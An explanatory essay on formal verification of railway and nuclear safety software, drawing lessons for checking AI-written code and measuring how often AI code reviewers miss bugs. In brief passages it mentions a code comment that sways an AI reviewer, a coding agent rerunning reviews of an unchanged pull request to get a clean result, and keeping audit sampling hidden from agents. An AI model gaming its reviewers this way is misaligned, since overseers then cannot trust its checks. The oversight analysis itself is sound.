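The second formula often produces false alarms. In the earlier example of two trains at opposite ends of a single-track section, the solver may propose that one train is in the section while the other waits at a green signal. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and a collision is one step away. But the corrected control program never gets into that state. The remedy, called *k*-induction, is to ask for *k* safe states in a row before the unsafe one:

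*P*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ *P*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ).

The solver must also show that the first *k* states of any run from the start are safe. A signal may turn green only while the section is empty and the other signal is red. This rule prevents any long enough run without repeated states from ending in the collision, so the false alarm disappears.

This made it practical to verify full-sized stations. RATP tried a tool from the Swedish company Prover Technology on metro line 3bis in 2009, alongside conventional testing, and then used it for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Alstom has used a similar tool from Systerel on metro lines in Amsterdam and elsewhere.

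Early studies checked design rules, such as that two opposing signals are never green together. Later studies checked directly that trains don't collide or derail, which also catches design rules too weak to prevent these accidents. These two properties apply to every station, and tools can generate their exact form from the track layout. A software team has a few properties that apply to every pull request, but most of what it wants from a pull request is new each time.

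### Proving a supplier's finished code

RATP wanted all its suppliers to use B, but European procurement rules didn't let it demand one method. EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods for the most critical software but allowed suppliers to rely on tests instead. So RATP developed PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model), a way to prove code that others had already written.

A translator first turns the supplier's code into a formal model. RATP's engineers write the safety requirements in the same notation, along with their assumptions about the equipment around the software. A proof engine that combines model checking with induction then tries to prove each requirement. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, and the engineers work out whether they have found a real fault or left out an assumption.

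RATP used PERF on the onboard computers of line 5 and the train control of line 13. Bonvoisin reports that each use revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' validation had missed, and that RATP fixed them before the systems entered service. Replacing validation tests with this kind of proof cut the overall validation workload by about 25%. The first use on a system cost about as much as conventional methods, and the savings came when the software changed and engineers could rerun the proofs.

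Bonvoisin headed the RATP division responsible for safety and reliability, and doesn't say how many bugs there were or what they would have done. Still, PERF is the closest railway precedent for checking AI-written code, because it doesn't matter to the proof who wrote the program or how. RATP did have to write the requirements itself, though. (Verifying finished software was a far more laborious business at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant.)

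### Checking the tables

An interlocking supplier usually writes one general program and adapts it to each station with configuration data, such as the track layout and the interlocking table. A proof of the general program typically assumes that these data meet certain conditions. If an engineer leaves section C out of route 1's row in the junction table, the program can send a train into an occupied platform even though it has been proved.

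RATP's team at Météor checked the data with a tool that reconstructed the track description from the files generated for the computers and compared the result with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this check alone exposed a great many errors. But RATP had written such tools separately for each project, and they proved hard to maintain.

OVADO, which ClearSy first developed for RATP, separates the rules from the program that applies them. Engineers write each rule in the B language, and the tool tests it against all the data. A rule might require, for example, that a route's row list every section between its signal and the next. When a requirement changes, engineers edit the rule without changing the tool.

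Siemens built a similar tool on ProB, a model checker for B. In a first trial, engineers deliberately corrupted a data set and expected ProB to find three errors. It found four, including a real defect that manual review had missed. One trial isn't enough to estimate how often manual review misses defects, but it shows that the engineers didn't know about every error in their own test data.

EN 50128 puts these tools in class T2 because they can miss an error but cannot introduce one. In several projects, a second, independently written tool repeats the check, so a bug in one tool is less likely to hide a bad entry. But if both tools use the same list of rules, neither will detect an error that the list doesn't cover.

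### Assumptions about everything else

The B proofs cover only software. In the systems Dehbonei and Mejia describe, only the application program was written in B, while engineers developed the small operating system under it by standard methods. The proofs also leave out sensors, motors, other computers and staff. The program can be provably correct and still cause an accident if one of these behaves differently from what the specification assumed.

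Event-B extends the B method to the whole system for this reason. Its models describe the trains, equipment and software together as a set of events that change the system's state. One Alstom controller tracks trains and tells them how far they may go. The B proofs showed that its code matched its specification, but couldn't show that the specified algorithm kept trains apart. To show that, engineers built an Event-B model that linked each train's actual position to the zone the software calculated around it.

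ClearSy used Event-B to prove that trains on the New York subway's Flushing Line would not collide, cross unlocked points or exceed the speed limit. Each proof needed assumptions about what the subsystems did, and ClearSy passed these on to the organisations involved. The assumptions may be the most useful result, since people can check them once they are written down.

ClearSy did check some of its assumptions on its platform-door project. The door controller had no direct link to the trains, so it recognised them with infrared and radar sensors. The engineers assumed in the B model that the sensors worked, and separately estimated how often outside disturbances would cause wrong readings. They then compared those estimates with what happened during an eight-month trial with around 96,000 trains. If disturbances had been too frequent for the required safety level, they would have had to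 redesign the controller.

Two official investigations show what happens when an assumption goes unchecked. In both incidents, a highly trusted safety computer responded correctly to the data it had. The investigators traced neither incident to a faulty proof, and neither tests the B method.

### The Cambrian line, 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, and equipment on board enforces them. The radio block centre was the trusted component, designed to SIL 4.

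It kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it had to get temporary ones again from a server called GEST, which was designed only to SIL 2. To compensate, the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on signallers to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list before they let trains run again.

The British Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes how this failed. Late on 19 October 2017 the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. GEST did not send it the temporary speed restrictions, but the screen showed them all as active, with green flags, and the signallers released the system. The next morning four trains ran without the restrictions. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h zone near a level crossing at about 80 km/h, which gave anyone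 crossing less than half the intended warning. Its driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

Inside GEST, one part of the program handled communication with the radio block centre and another handled the screen. A third part passed data between them, and it had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The other two kept running, so the alarms for broken connections did not go off, and nothing monitored the third. The screen received new data only when something changed, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

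The radio block centre could not detect that restrictions were missing, because the list would also have been empty on a day with none. The train's onboard equipment enforced the limit it received. The signallers were supposed to be the independent check, but their screen was fed by the same failed part of the program. An engineer who approves a code change after reading only the AI author's summary of it is in a similar position.

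The lack of independence began with the requirements. The screen always had to show the actual restrictions, but its data did not have to take a separate path from the upload. Ansaldo's French office wrote the software requirements and its Spanish office wrote the code, probably without knowing that separate paths mattered. The validation test for the screen didn't cover such a failure. Network Rail, which owns the line, and an independent assessor both reviewed the safety documents and missed the gap.

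The documents also relied on a French high-speed line that was to use the same design. Before that line opened, its engineers moved the temporary restrictions into permanent memory for operational reasons, which happened to remove the weakness. The Cambrian system kept the old arrangement, and Ansaldo considered a later change unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

After the incident, staff at first followed each restart by re-entering every restriction by hand and sending out a test train. Later they restarted the system a second time and verified the upload with a separate data logger. RAIB recommended a technical solution to SIL 4 that would end the reliance on such procedures. It also recommended that Network Rail follow a stricter process when buying safety software. According to its letters, the rail regulator closed the recommendation on buying software in March 2023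 (Stewart, 2023) and the one on the technical solution a year later (Stewart, 2024).

### The Tsuen Wan line, 2019

Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was testing a new signalling system on its Tsuen Wan line when two trains collided outside Central station at about 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019. The line was closed to passengers. One train was arriving and the other was leaving over the same crossover, a track that connects the two main tracks. One driver was hurt.

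The trusted component was the automatic train protection, which should never have let both trains onto the crossover. It ran on a primary computer with two backups. According to a paper submitted to LegCo, Hong Kong's legislature, the contract required the last backup to avoid common-mode failure, in which bad data from the first two computers would bring it down too. The first two would therefore send it only part of their data. Before taking over, it had to re-create the rest, including the list of places where trains could conflict.

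In June 2017 the contractor, Thales, discovered that the program didn't follow this design, and in July it changed the software, which introduced a new mistake. The investigation by the government's engineering department, EMSD (2019), found that after the switch to the last backup, the system failed to create the data for the crossover. Without that data, the train protection system had no record that the two routes conflicted. MTR's staff were practising the switch to that backup on the night of the collision.

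On the Cambrian line, two functions that should have been independent shared one part of a program. At Tsuen Wan, the designers kept the backup's data separate, but the backup then lacked a piece it needed. Both systems treated missing data as if there were no danger. A railway track circuit does the opposite and shows a train when its battery is dead. Code pipelines can fail as the Cambrian and Tsuen Wan systems did, since some test programs report success when they find no tests to run. A validator should have a list of expected checks and reject the change if any are missing.

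The error also came from a repair and went unnoticed for 20 months. A proof or test of the earlier version would not have revealed it, which is a reason to repeat every check after every change, including fixes.

MTR suspended all train tests of the new system straight after the collision, according to the LegCo paper. The government said it would let the tests resume only once MTR had finished the remedial work and EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe. According to Tang's (2019) blog summary, MTR's recommendations included replacing the software design team, making changes traceable, bringing in an external software assessor and improving the training simulator. Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post that EMSD also warned MTR against relying too heavily on its contractor. By November 2022, MTR expected to introduce the system in 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New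 Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

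## How nuclear shutdown software was verified

Engineers had already written and tested the shutdown software for the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario when the regulator concluded that it could not judge whether the software was adequate. A team that receives a pull request from an AI agent is in a similar position. It has finished code, passing tests and a loose description of what the code is for.

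### Finished code, loose requirements

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the heavy water around the fuel. Each system has three computers and acts when at least two of them detect a dangerous condition. The two systems have separate sensors, different makes of computer and different programming languages. Other computers control the reactor in normal operation.

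*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) drew on interviews with the utility, the developer, the regulator and their advisers. It put the software at about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the rod system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the liquid system and 6,000 lines of assembler (low-level processor instructions) across both. A more exact count of the rod system, requested for the survey, came to about 2,500 executable lines and nearly 20,000 lines of comments, so at least one of the two programs was quite small.

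These shutdown systems were Canada's first nuclear safety systems to run on software. Ontario Hydro, the utility, expected computers to save it C$1 million and make late design changes easier. AECL, the state-owned company that developed the systems, modelled them on an older hard-wired design. In 1985 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), objected that coding had begun before the specification was issued. The specification was written in English and pseudocode (informal, program-like text) and left room for engineering judgement.

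The developers had tested the software thoroughly, with at least one test for every statement in the specification. *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, by Asmis, who was responsible for accepting such software at the AECB, explains why this didn't satisfy the AECB. Engineers test a containment building at 115% of its design pressure, and if it holds, they can expect it to hold at lower pressures. Software has no such continuity, so a program can handle the inputs 4 and 6 correctly and still fail on 5.

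In 1987 the AECB hired David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, who recommended restructuring and rewriting the shutdown code. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good record in testing and that a rewrite could introduce new faults. After a long deadlock, the two sides agreed in 1989 to keep the code and compare it mathematically with its requirements. Ontario Hydro had to show that the code did what the specification required and nothing else.

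### Three teams and two sets of tables

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) describe the verification procedure in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. A requirements team wrote down the required behaviour of each shutdown system as tables with exact mathematical conditions. A code team worked out from the program text what each subprogram did and wrote that as tables too. A comparison team, independent of the code team, then checked whether the two sets of tables agreed.

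An invented example, much simpler than Darlington's real trip for excessive neutron power, shows how this works. Suppose a sensor reports reactor power *p* in whole per cent of full power. The old English specification calls for a trip "when power exceeds the 120% limit" and a reset "when it has dropped clearly below". The requirements team asks the reactor specialists what this means. They answer that their accident calculations assume a trip at 120 itself, and that "clearly below" means under 118. The team writes:

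| Condition | Sensor trip |
|---|---|
| *p* ≥ 120 | on |
| 118 ≤ *p* < 120 | stays as it was |
| *p* < 118 | off |

A valid table has to pass two checks. It must be complete, so that at least one condition is true for every possible input, and disjoint, so that no two conditions are ever true together. With *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for the three conditions, and ∨ for "or", the formula

*c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ *c*₃

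must always be true, and *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂, *c*₁ ∧ *c*₃ and *c*₂ ∧ *c*₃ must always be false. If someone had written *p* > 120 in the top row, no row would cover a reading of exactly 120, and the completeness check would expose the gap.

Meanwhile, the code team reads this fragment:

```
D = P - 120
IF D > 0 THEN TRIP = ON
IF D < -2 THEN TRIP = OFF
```

The team eliminates the intermediate variable D by substitution. D > 0 means *p* > 120, and D < −2 means *p* < 118. For readings from 118 to 120, the trip stays as it was.

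The comparison team finds that the tables differ at one value. If the power rises to 120 and stays there, the requirements table has the trip on, but the code leaves it off. A good tester would probably try 120, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. Comparing the tables reveals the mismatch without anyone having to think of that test.

At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety specialists had to resolve each discrepancy, and programmers changed the code only when the discrepancy affected safety. The regulator's consultant, Richard Taylor, checked the proofs by redoing many of them and asked questions wherever the results differed.

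The requirements team based its tables on the existing documents and on experts' knowledge of shutdown systems. If it had copied them from the code, the two sets would have matched and the comparison would have been worthless. The same problem arises when a coding agent writes a specification to fit the code it has just finished.

Ontario Hydro also had to show that the code did nothing extra, which is also relevant to AI-written changes. Tests derived from a specification exercise the behavior it describes, so they can easily miss a feature that nobody requested, whereas a table derived from the code includes it.

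### What the inspection found

Kelly, who worked on the verification, describes the working conditions in the slides *Parnas Tables*. Parnas had advised that inspectors need quiet time to think, breaks, and evenings and weekends off. But Kelly and many others worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, passing spreadsheets around a network of Macs. They had almost no software to help with the proofs. The tables for a sample subprogram with 34 executable lines filled about 21 pages.

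The participants disagree about what this achieved. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the inspection exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements tables for the rod system, found no major discrepancies. Chan thought the proofs did little beyond convincing the regulator. Kelly argues that the whole exercise did not increase safety.

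That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Craigen and colleagues, who report that engineers changed the code in a few places where safety was at issue. But they don't describe the major error, so we can't judge how dangerous it was. They also report that Ontario Hydro used a fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works backwards through the code to find what could cause it. The analysis found no error that could cause a hazard, but it led to 42 changes. According to Kelly, the AECB considered an earlier verification of this kind inadequate.

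Kelly's stronger objection is that the tables left out the compiler, the timing and the kernel (the core program that the rest runs on). These are part of the *trusted base*, everything that must be right for a verdict to be trustworthy. Asmis explains that the AECB deliberately left out the tools that turned the code into an executable program. Those tools had proved reliable in service, and the AECB relied on tests to check them. It demanded rigorous inspection of the step from informal English to code, because people had done that by hand. A team applying the same rule to AI-written code would inspect the step from a plain-language task to code most rigorously.

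### A licence that allowed no changes

The AECB licensed the plant for full power in February 1990. In its letter, the AECB called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and required a redesign. The licence ran for a limited number of years and, as Wassyng and colleagues report, allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The regulator believed that judging even one change would mean repeating the entire verification.

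Most software teams merge changes every day, so this restriction would be unworkable for them. The proof covered one version of a program whose structure made it hard to tell what a change would affect.

The verification took an estimated 35 person-years. Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the shutdown computers at about C$16 million including hardware, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly gives much higher figures, over $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. The $18 million matches a rough calculation in the slides, which multiplies 60 people by 60 hours a week, 52 weeks and $100 an hour. Ontario Hydro's managers recalled a peak of 25 to 30 people, so Craigen and colleagues' lower figure looks more reliable.

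The delay probably cost far more than the verification. Each month without a licence cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, and the software problems held up the licence for at least two to three months, perhaps as long as a year. Even a two-month delay would have cost C$40 million, whereas the design was meant to save C$1 million. However, Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the plant.

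Wassyng and colleagues conclude that verifying software after development is much harder than it needs to be. Wassyng worked on both the original verification and the redesign, so their judgement is informed but not independent. Darlington also had problems that another project might avoid. The engineers had to formalise the requirements first, the method kept changing while they used it, and they made the comparisons by hand. Craigen and colleagues thought the theorem provers of the time could have saved much of the labour. RATP's first proof of a supplier's finished code, made with better tools, cost only about as much as conventional validation.

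### The redesign

In the 1990s, Ontario Hydro and AECL rewrote both systems with verification in mind. They again described the requirements in tables, but this time they finished the requirements before the design, and the design before the code. Verifiers compared the design with the requirements and then the code with the design. Each comparison covered a smaller gap than the one in the original verification, which had gone from the code almost all the way back to the requirements.

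Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, give the condition that the design had to meet:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN.

REQ is the required relation between physical quantities, such as temperatures, and the system's actions. IN describes how the sensors turn those quantities into numbers, SOF describes what the software does with the numbers, and OUT describes how the hardware turns the results into actions. The symbol ∘ means that the functions run in order from right to left.

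For example, coolant at 500.3 kelvin might produce 3.4 volts at a sensor, which a converter turns into the number 2785. The software turns that number back into 500 kelvin before checking whether to trip the reactor. The 0.3 kelvin difference is acceptable only if the requirements allow it, so the engineers also had to specify tolerances.

A single proof of this equation would have been unmanageable, so the verifiers divided the design into more than 200 blocks. They proved about 70% of the blocks with PVS, an automated theorem prover that took its input from the same documents the engineers used. The remaining blocks mostly involved timing or the order in which parts of the program ran, and the verifiers wrote arguments for those by hand.

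The verifiers also repeated by hand everything they had done with the tools, because nobody had qualified the PVS theorem prover to the standard of a shutdown system and an error in it could have caused them to miss a design fault. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different provers in future, which would be much less work than repeating everything by hand.

The designers put each likely change in its own module so that it would not affect the rest of the program. They also wrote many constants as ranges. For example, a proof that holds for every trip limit from 110 to 125 still holds when someone changes the limit from 120 to 118. When a larger change did affect the proofs, engineers could rerun all the PVS proofs overnight to see which had failed.

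The verifiers also looked for behaviour in the design that the requirements did not mention. Wassyng and Lawford (2005), in *Software tools for safety-critical software development*, report that designers often add such behaviour for good reasons, for example by introducing an extra quantity to make the calculation faster. The verifiers had to show that each addition was justified and could not interfere with required behaviour.

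This time the regulator agreed to the development process in advance, then examined only part of the finished software in detail. The developers couldn't predict which part it would choose, so they had to do all of the work properly. A software team could have a person examine a sample of merged pull requests in the same way, provided it didn't reveal the selection to the coding agent or the AI reviewer in advance.

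None of this replaced testing. Lawford and Wassyng point out that a proof is about a model of the system, whereas a test runs the real one.

### Sizewell B

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main one depends on software, which *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes as about 100,000 lines long. The other is much simpler and is hard-wired, with no software.

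The main program is so large because, besides deciding when to trip, it tests its own hardware and manages spare equipment so that the system stays available. These functions are useful, but each adds code that could contain a fault. A code validator can grow in the same way when its team adds caching, automatic retries and rules for skipping tests that seem irrelevant.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program this complex was entirely correct, meaning that no combination of inputs, however rare, could expose a design fault. The requirement was instead that the system fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. This limits its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protection system fails to act when needed.

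A target of this kind allows for the software probably containing faults and requires only that they rarely cause failures. Evidence that the software meets it can include long test runs without a failure, the quality of the developers and their process, and extensive static analysis that finds no faults. All of these can be good evidence even if a fault remains.

The hard-wired system does so little that engineers might have been able to claim it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby expect that a regulator would accept high confidence in such a claim, but not certainty. Their paper is about how to combine that confidence with the failure rate of the larger system.

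### Model checking in Finland

The Finnish research centre VTT has used model checking since 2008 to look for faults in nuclear control logic. Engineers usually draw this logic as a diagram of connected blocks, such as "and" gates, timers and memory elements. VTT's analysts model the diagram, write down properties the logic should have and check them with the model checker NuSMV.

*Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) summarises VTT's work at three plants. VTT checked protection functions at the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor for the Finnish regulator. It also checked replacement control systems for the two reactors at Loviisa for the utility Fortum. At Hanhikivi 1, which was still being planned, VTT checked the functional architecture, an early description of what each safety function should do.

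By 2020 VTT had found 66 design issues that its clients confirmed. Pakonen counts how many had each of these features:

| Feature | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment could act when it shouldn't | 22 | 33% |
| The issue depended on very exact timing, down to milliseconds | 20 | 30% |
| An operator's wrong or badly timed action was a main cause | 18 | 27% |
| The issue arose from the interaction of several systems | 8 | 12% |
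| The logic could freeze permanently in one output state | 5 | 8% |

The categories overlap, and none is for unclear requirements. Ambiguous specifications were among the problems at Hanhikivi 1, but Pakonen's breakdown doesn't show how many of the 66 issues they caused. The possible consequences ranged from a failed routine test to the loss of a safety function. VTT checked only selected functions, so 66 is not an estimate of the number of faults in the plants' control systems.

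One issue, which Pakonen simplifies and disguises, involved a safety function that switches between a high and a low target value. Once the temperature is back to normal, an operator should be able to reset the target to the low value. In the logic used for such properties, **G** means "in every state" and **X** means "in the next state", and the requirement becomes

**G** (((*active* ∧ *high* ∧ ¬*reset*) ∧ **X** (*normal* ∧ *reset*)) → **X** *low*).

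If the function is active with the high target and nobody is pressing reset, and in the next state the temperature is normal and someone is pressing reset, the target must be low in that state.

NuSMV found a sequence of events that breaks this rule. The operator presses reset while the temperature is still high. When the temperature returns to normal, the early reset clears an internal signal that the logic needs in order to lower the target. The target then stays high until the temperature has fallen further. An operator would have little reason to press reset that early, so a tester might well not try it. The original model had about 66 trillion reachable states, and each check took between 5 and 15 seconds.

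The analyst found this problem while checking a requirement that didn't directly concern the reset. So searching for violations of one property can expose other faults.

Another case resembles the missing data on the Cambrian and Tsuen Wan lines. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes logic that was never supposed to base control on a faulty target value. NuSMV found a starting state in which too many of the redundant sensors had failed. In that state, the block that selected a measurement output a preset default value instead.

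In its early projects, VTT assumed that the hardware running the logic never failed. Its researchers later added single hardware failures to models from the industrial projects, which barely increased computing time. The work has continued, and *Model-Checking I&C Logics* (2023) lists funding from a national research programme that runs until 2028.

Fortum values the method mainly because it finds faults during design. Later changes to a nuclear safety system need internal approval, and major ones also need the regulator's approval. Finland's regulator also sees the results as useful for judging suppliers, since even a defect with no direct effect on safety can be evidence of how carefully the supplier works. A software team could similarly use its validator's rejections to decide which agents' changes need closer human review.

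Writing the properties remains one of the main difficulties, but they often have similar forms. Nine general forms account for 56 of the 66 issues. The form that found the most issues, 13, was **G** (*p* → *q*), meaning that whenever *p* is true, so is *q*. A messaging service could use this form to require that whenever someone opens a message, that person is its sender or a recipient. A team can reuse the form for other features, but it has to work out *p* and *q* for each one.

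## What an AI code reviewer does and how often it is wrong

An AI reviewer finishes in minutes, unlike Darlington's verifiers, because it gives an opinion about the code rather than a proof. The opinion's usefulness depends on how many defects the reviewer misses, how many of its findings are wrong, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

### One review, step by step

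The simplest AI reviewer receives only the pull request's title, description and changed lines. The earlier payment change charges a customer twice if the connection drops. If that change retries a failed payment by calling a function in another file, this reviewer can't determine whether the second call charges the customer again.

Many AI reviewers can open the rest of the repository, and some can run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could both open the repository and run code.

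Anthropic documents the steps of its own product, Code Review:

1. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.
2. A verification step compares each candidate finding with what the code actually does and drops the false alarms.
3. The system merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.
4. It posts each finding as a comment on the lines concerned, along with a summary.

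For the payment change, the agents might flag the double charge, a confusing variable name and a crash when the basket is empty. The verification step drops the crash because an earlier function already rejects empty baskets, and the double charge goes to the top of the list.

The filtering is imperfect because, according to *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a model has the same biases when it criticises its own findings, and conventional program analysis can confirm only a narrow class of findings.

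Some reviewers vote on the change or attach a fix. Anthropic's always reports a "neutral" result, which neither approves nor blocks the change. A team that wants to block merges has to write its own rule based on the number of serious findings. The result is also neutral when a review crashes or times out, so a rule that blocks only when there is a serious finding would let the change through unreviewed.

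Even a completed review with no comments doesn't mean that the reviewer found nothing suspicious. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to report a finding only if the expected benefit is worth the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues write this as

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm).

Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of being right and would save an hour of later work. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 60 − 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 22 minutes, so the finding is worth posting. With a 20% chance of being right, the result is −6 minutes, so it should not be posted. OpenAI chose to miss some real bugs in this way because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. That is sensible when a person makes the final decision. If nobody else will read the change, a 20% chance that it charges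 a customer twice is well worth reporting.

### How many known defects a reviewer finds

*Recall* is the share of known defects that a reviewer reports. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent measurement of it. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. In half of these, a human reviewer had pointed out a bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers identified it by tracing a later fix back to the pull request that introduced it.

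Each AI reviewer received the whole repository as it stood at the time, with no hint that the change contained a bug, and wrote a ranked list of findings. Three language models then voted on whether any finding described the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' on a sample of 40 reviews.

| Model | Bugs humans caught before the merge: top finding / top five | Bugs found only after the merge: top finding / top five | Findings per review |
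|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% / 59.1% | 27.0% / 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% / 70.0% | 32.0% / 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% / 65.6% | 29.6% / 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% / 79.6% | 36.2% / 64.2% | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 5 found about four in five of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and nearly two in three of those they had missed. Averaged over both groups, recall rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months. Recall rose much less for the top finding alone than for the top five. Most of the gain came from further down the list, which had become almost three times as long. The study didn't count how many of the other findings were wrong.

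The same models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from two very large private repositories. In those repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explains only about a fifth of the drop in performance. Some of the open-source code, including later repairs, may have been in the models' training data, while the private code was not. A company with a large private codebase should therefore expect results closer to those from the private repositories.

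AI reviewers usually opened the file containing the bug, even when they missed the bug. They opened that file in 95.6% of runs, reported something about it in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%. They were more likely to miss a bug when the change was large or was meant to fix another bug, in the latter case perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. Text inside the change can also sway a reviewer, such as a code comment that describes a faulty line as correct.

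Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewers found about a third of 174 known defects from 11 open-source Python projects. Most of these reviewers used older models, saw only the changed lines and couldn't run any code, so the result is weak evidence about the best current products. *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that such agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what merges, and this still holds for a reviewer that misses one bug in five.

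The measured error rate also depends on how reviews are scored. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revised each change by following the AI review, and the review counted as a success if the revised code passed. Four tools together succeeded on only about 40% of the tasks. In one failure, Claude Code and the human reviewer had both noticed that a database field was limited to 200 characters. Claude Code suggested considering a higher limit, but the test accepted only a field type with no limit. A model acting as judge counted the two comments as the same concern. Both verdicts are defensible, since the judge evaluated whether the review found the problem and the test checked whether following the review solved it.

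These studies can include only defects that someone has found. Undiscovered bugs are probably harder to spot than known ones, so the true miss rate is probably higher than any figure here.

### How many findings are wrong

Companies that run AI reviewers publish very different figures. Anthropic uses Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect (InfoQ, 2026). At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

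Neither figure is a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's 1% leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking. At OpenAI, an author may agree with a comment but decide the problem is too small to fix, or follow a mistaken suggestion because it does no harm. The share of wrong findings could lie almost anywhere between the two numbers.

Pereira and colleagues had three language models sort comments into those that hit the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. By this measure, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The 78% is a lenient figure, because the models had instructions to call a comment noise only if it was really unhelpful. On a sample of 60 comments, one of the models agreed with the majority of three human experts 71.7% of the time, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

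Outside a managed product, false alarms can be overwhelming. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders who reported security holes. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they closed the scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The maintainers decided which reports counted as confirmed, and they had good reason to reject any they could not reproduce.

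A reviewer that votes can err by accepting faulty code or by rejecting correct code, and changing its instructions may reduce one error only by increasing the other. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged solutions to short programming problems. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 19 to 0 on one problem set, but wrongly rejected ones rose from 184 to 451. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer errors of both kinds. If a validator runs after the reviewer, a wrong rejection causes delay and rework, while a wrong acceptance leaves only the validator to catch the fault.

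### The same change, reviewed twice

Unlike a validator, an AI reviewer may give different answers when it checks the same code twice. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk, a company that sells security tools, had language models scan the same JavaScript code five times under identical conditions and used its own analyser's findings as the reference. Of the 158 reference vulnerabilities that the models found at least once, 134 turned up in all five runs. The models also reported 161 problems that the analyser had not, of which 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in one.

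Snyk has an interest in treating its analyser as the standard, and some of the 161 may be real vulnerabilities that it missed. Even so, a developer would get a noticeably different list from one run to the next.

Overall verdicts can also vary between reviews of the same pull request. In *VeeReview* (2026), a fairly small open model scored 19 pull requests three times each, and all three overall scores matched for only five. Teams should therefore not let a coding agent rerun the review of an unchanged pull request just to get a clean result.

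The variation is useful if the team combines the findings of several runs. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, raised a combined score for recall and accuracy by up to 43.67% this way. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a newer model. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before the merge, and pooling five reviews raised this to 70.4%, at more than five times the cost.

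That small gain shows that most of the missed bugs are ones this model tends to miss each time it reviews the code. If each review had missed 34.4% of the bugs independently of the others, all five would have missed the same bug only 0.344⁵ ≈ 0.5% of the time, but the pooled review missed almost 30%. The system that pools the reviews may also discard some correct findings, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

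### When the writer and the reviewer are alike

The same problem arises between author and reviewer. If the model that wrote the payment code left out handling for a dropped connection, a second copy reviewing the code may miss the omission too.

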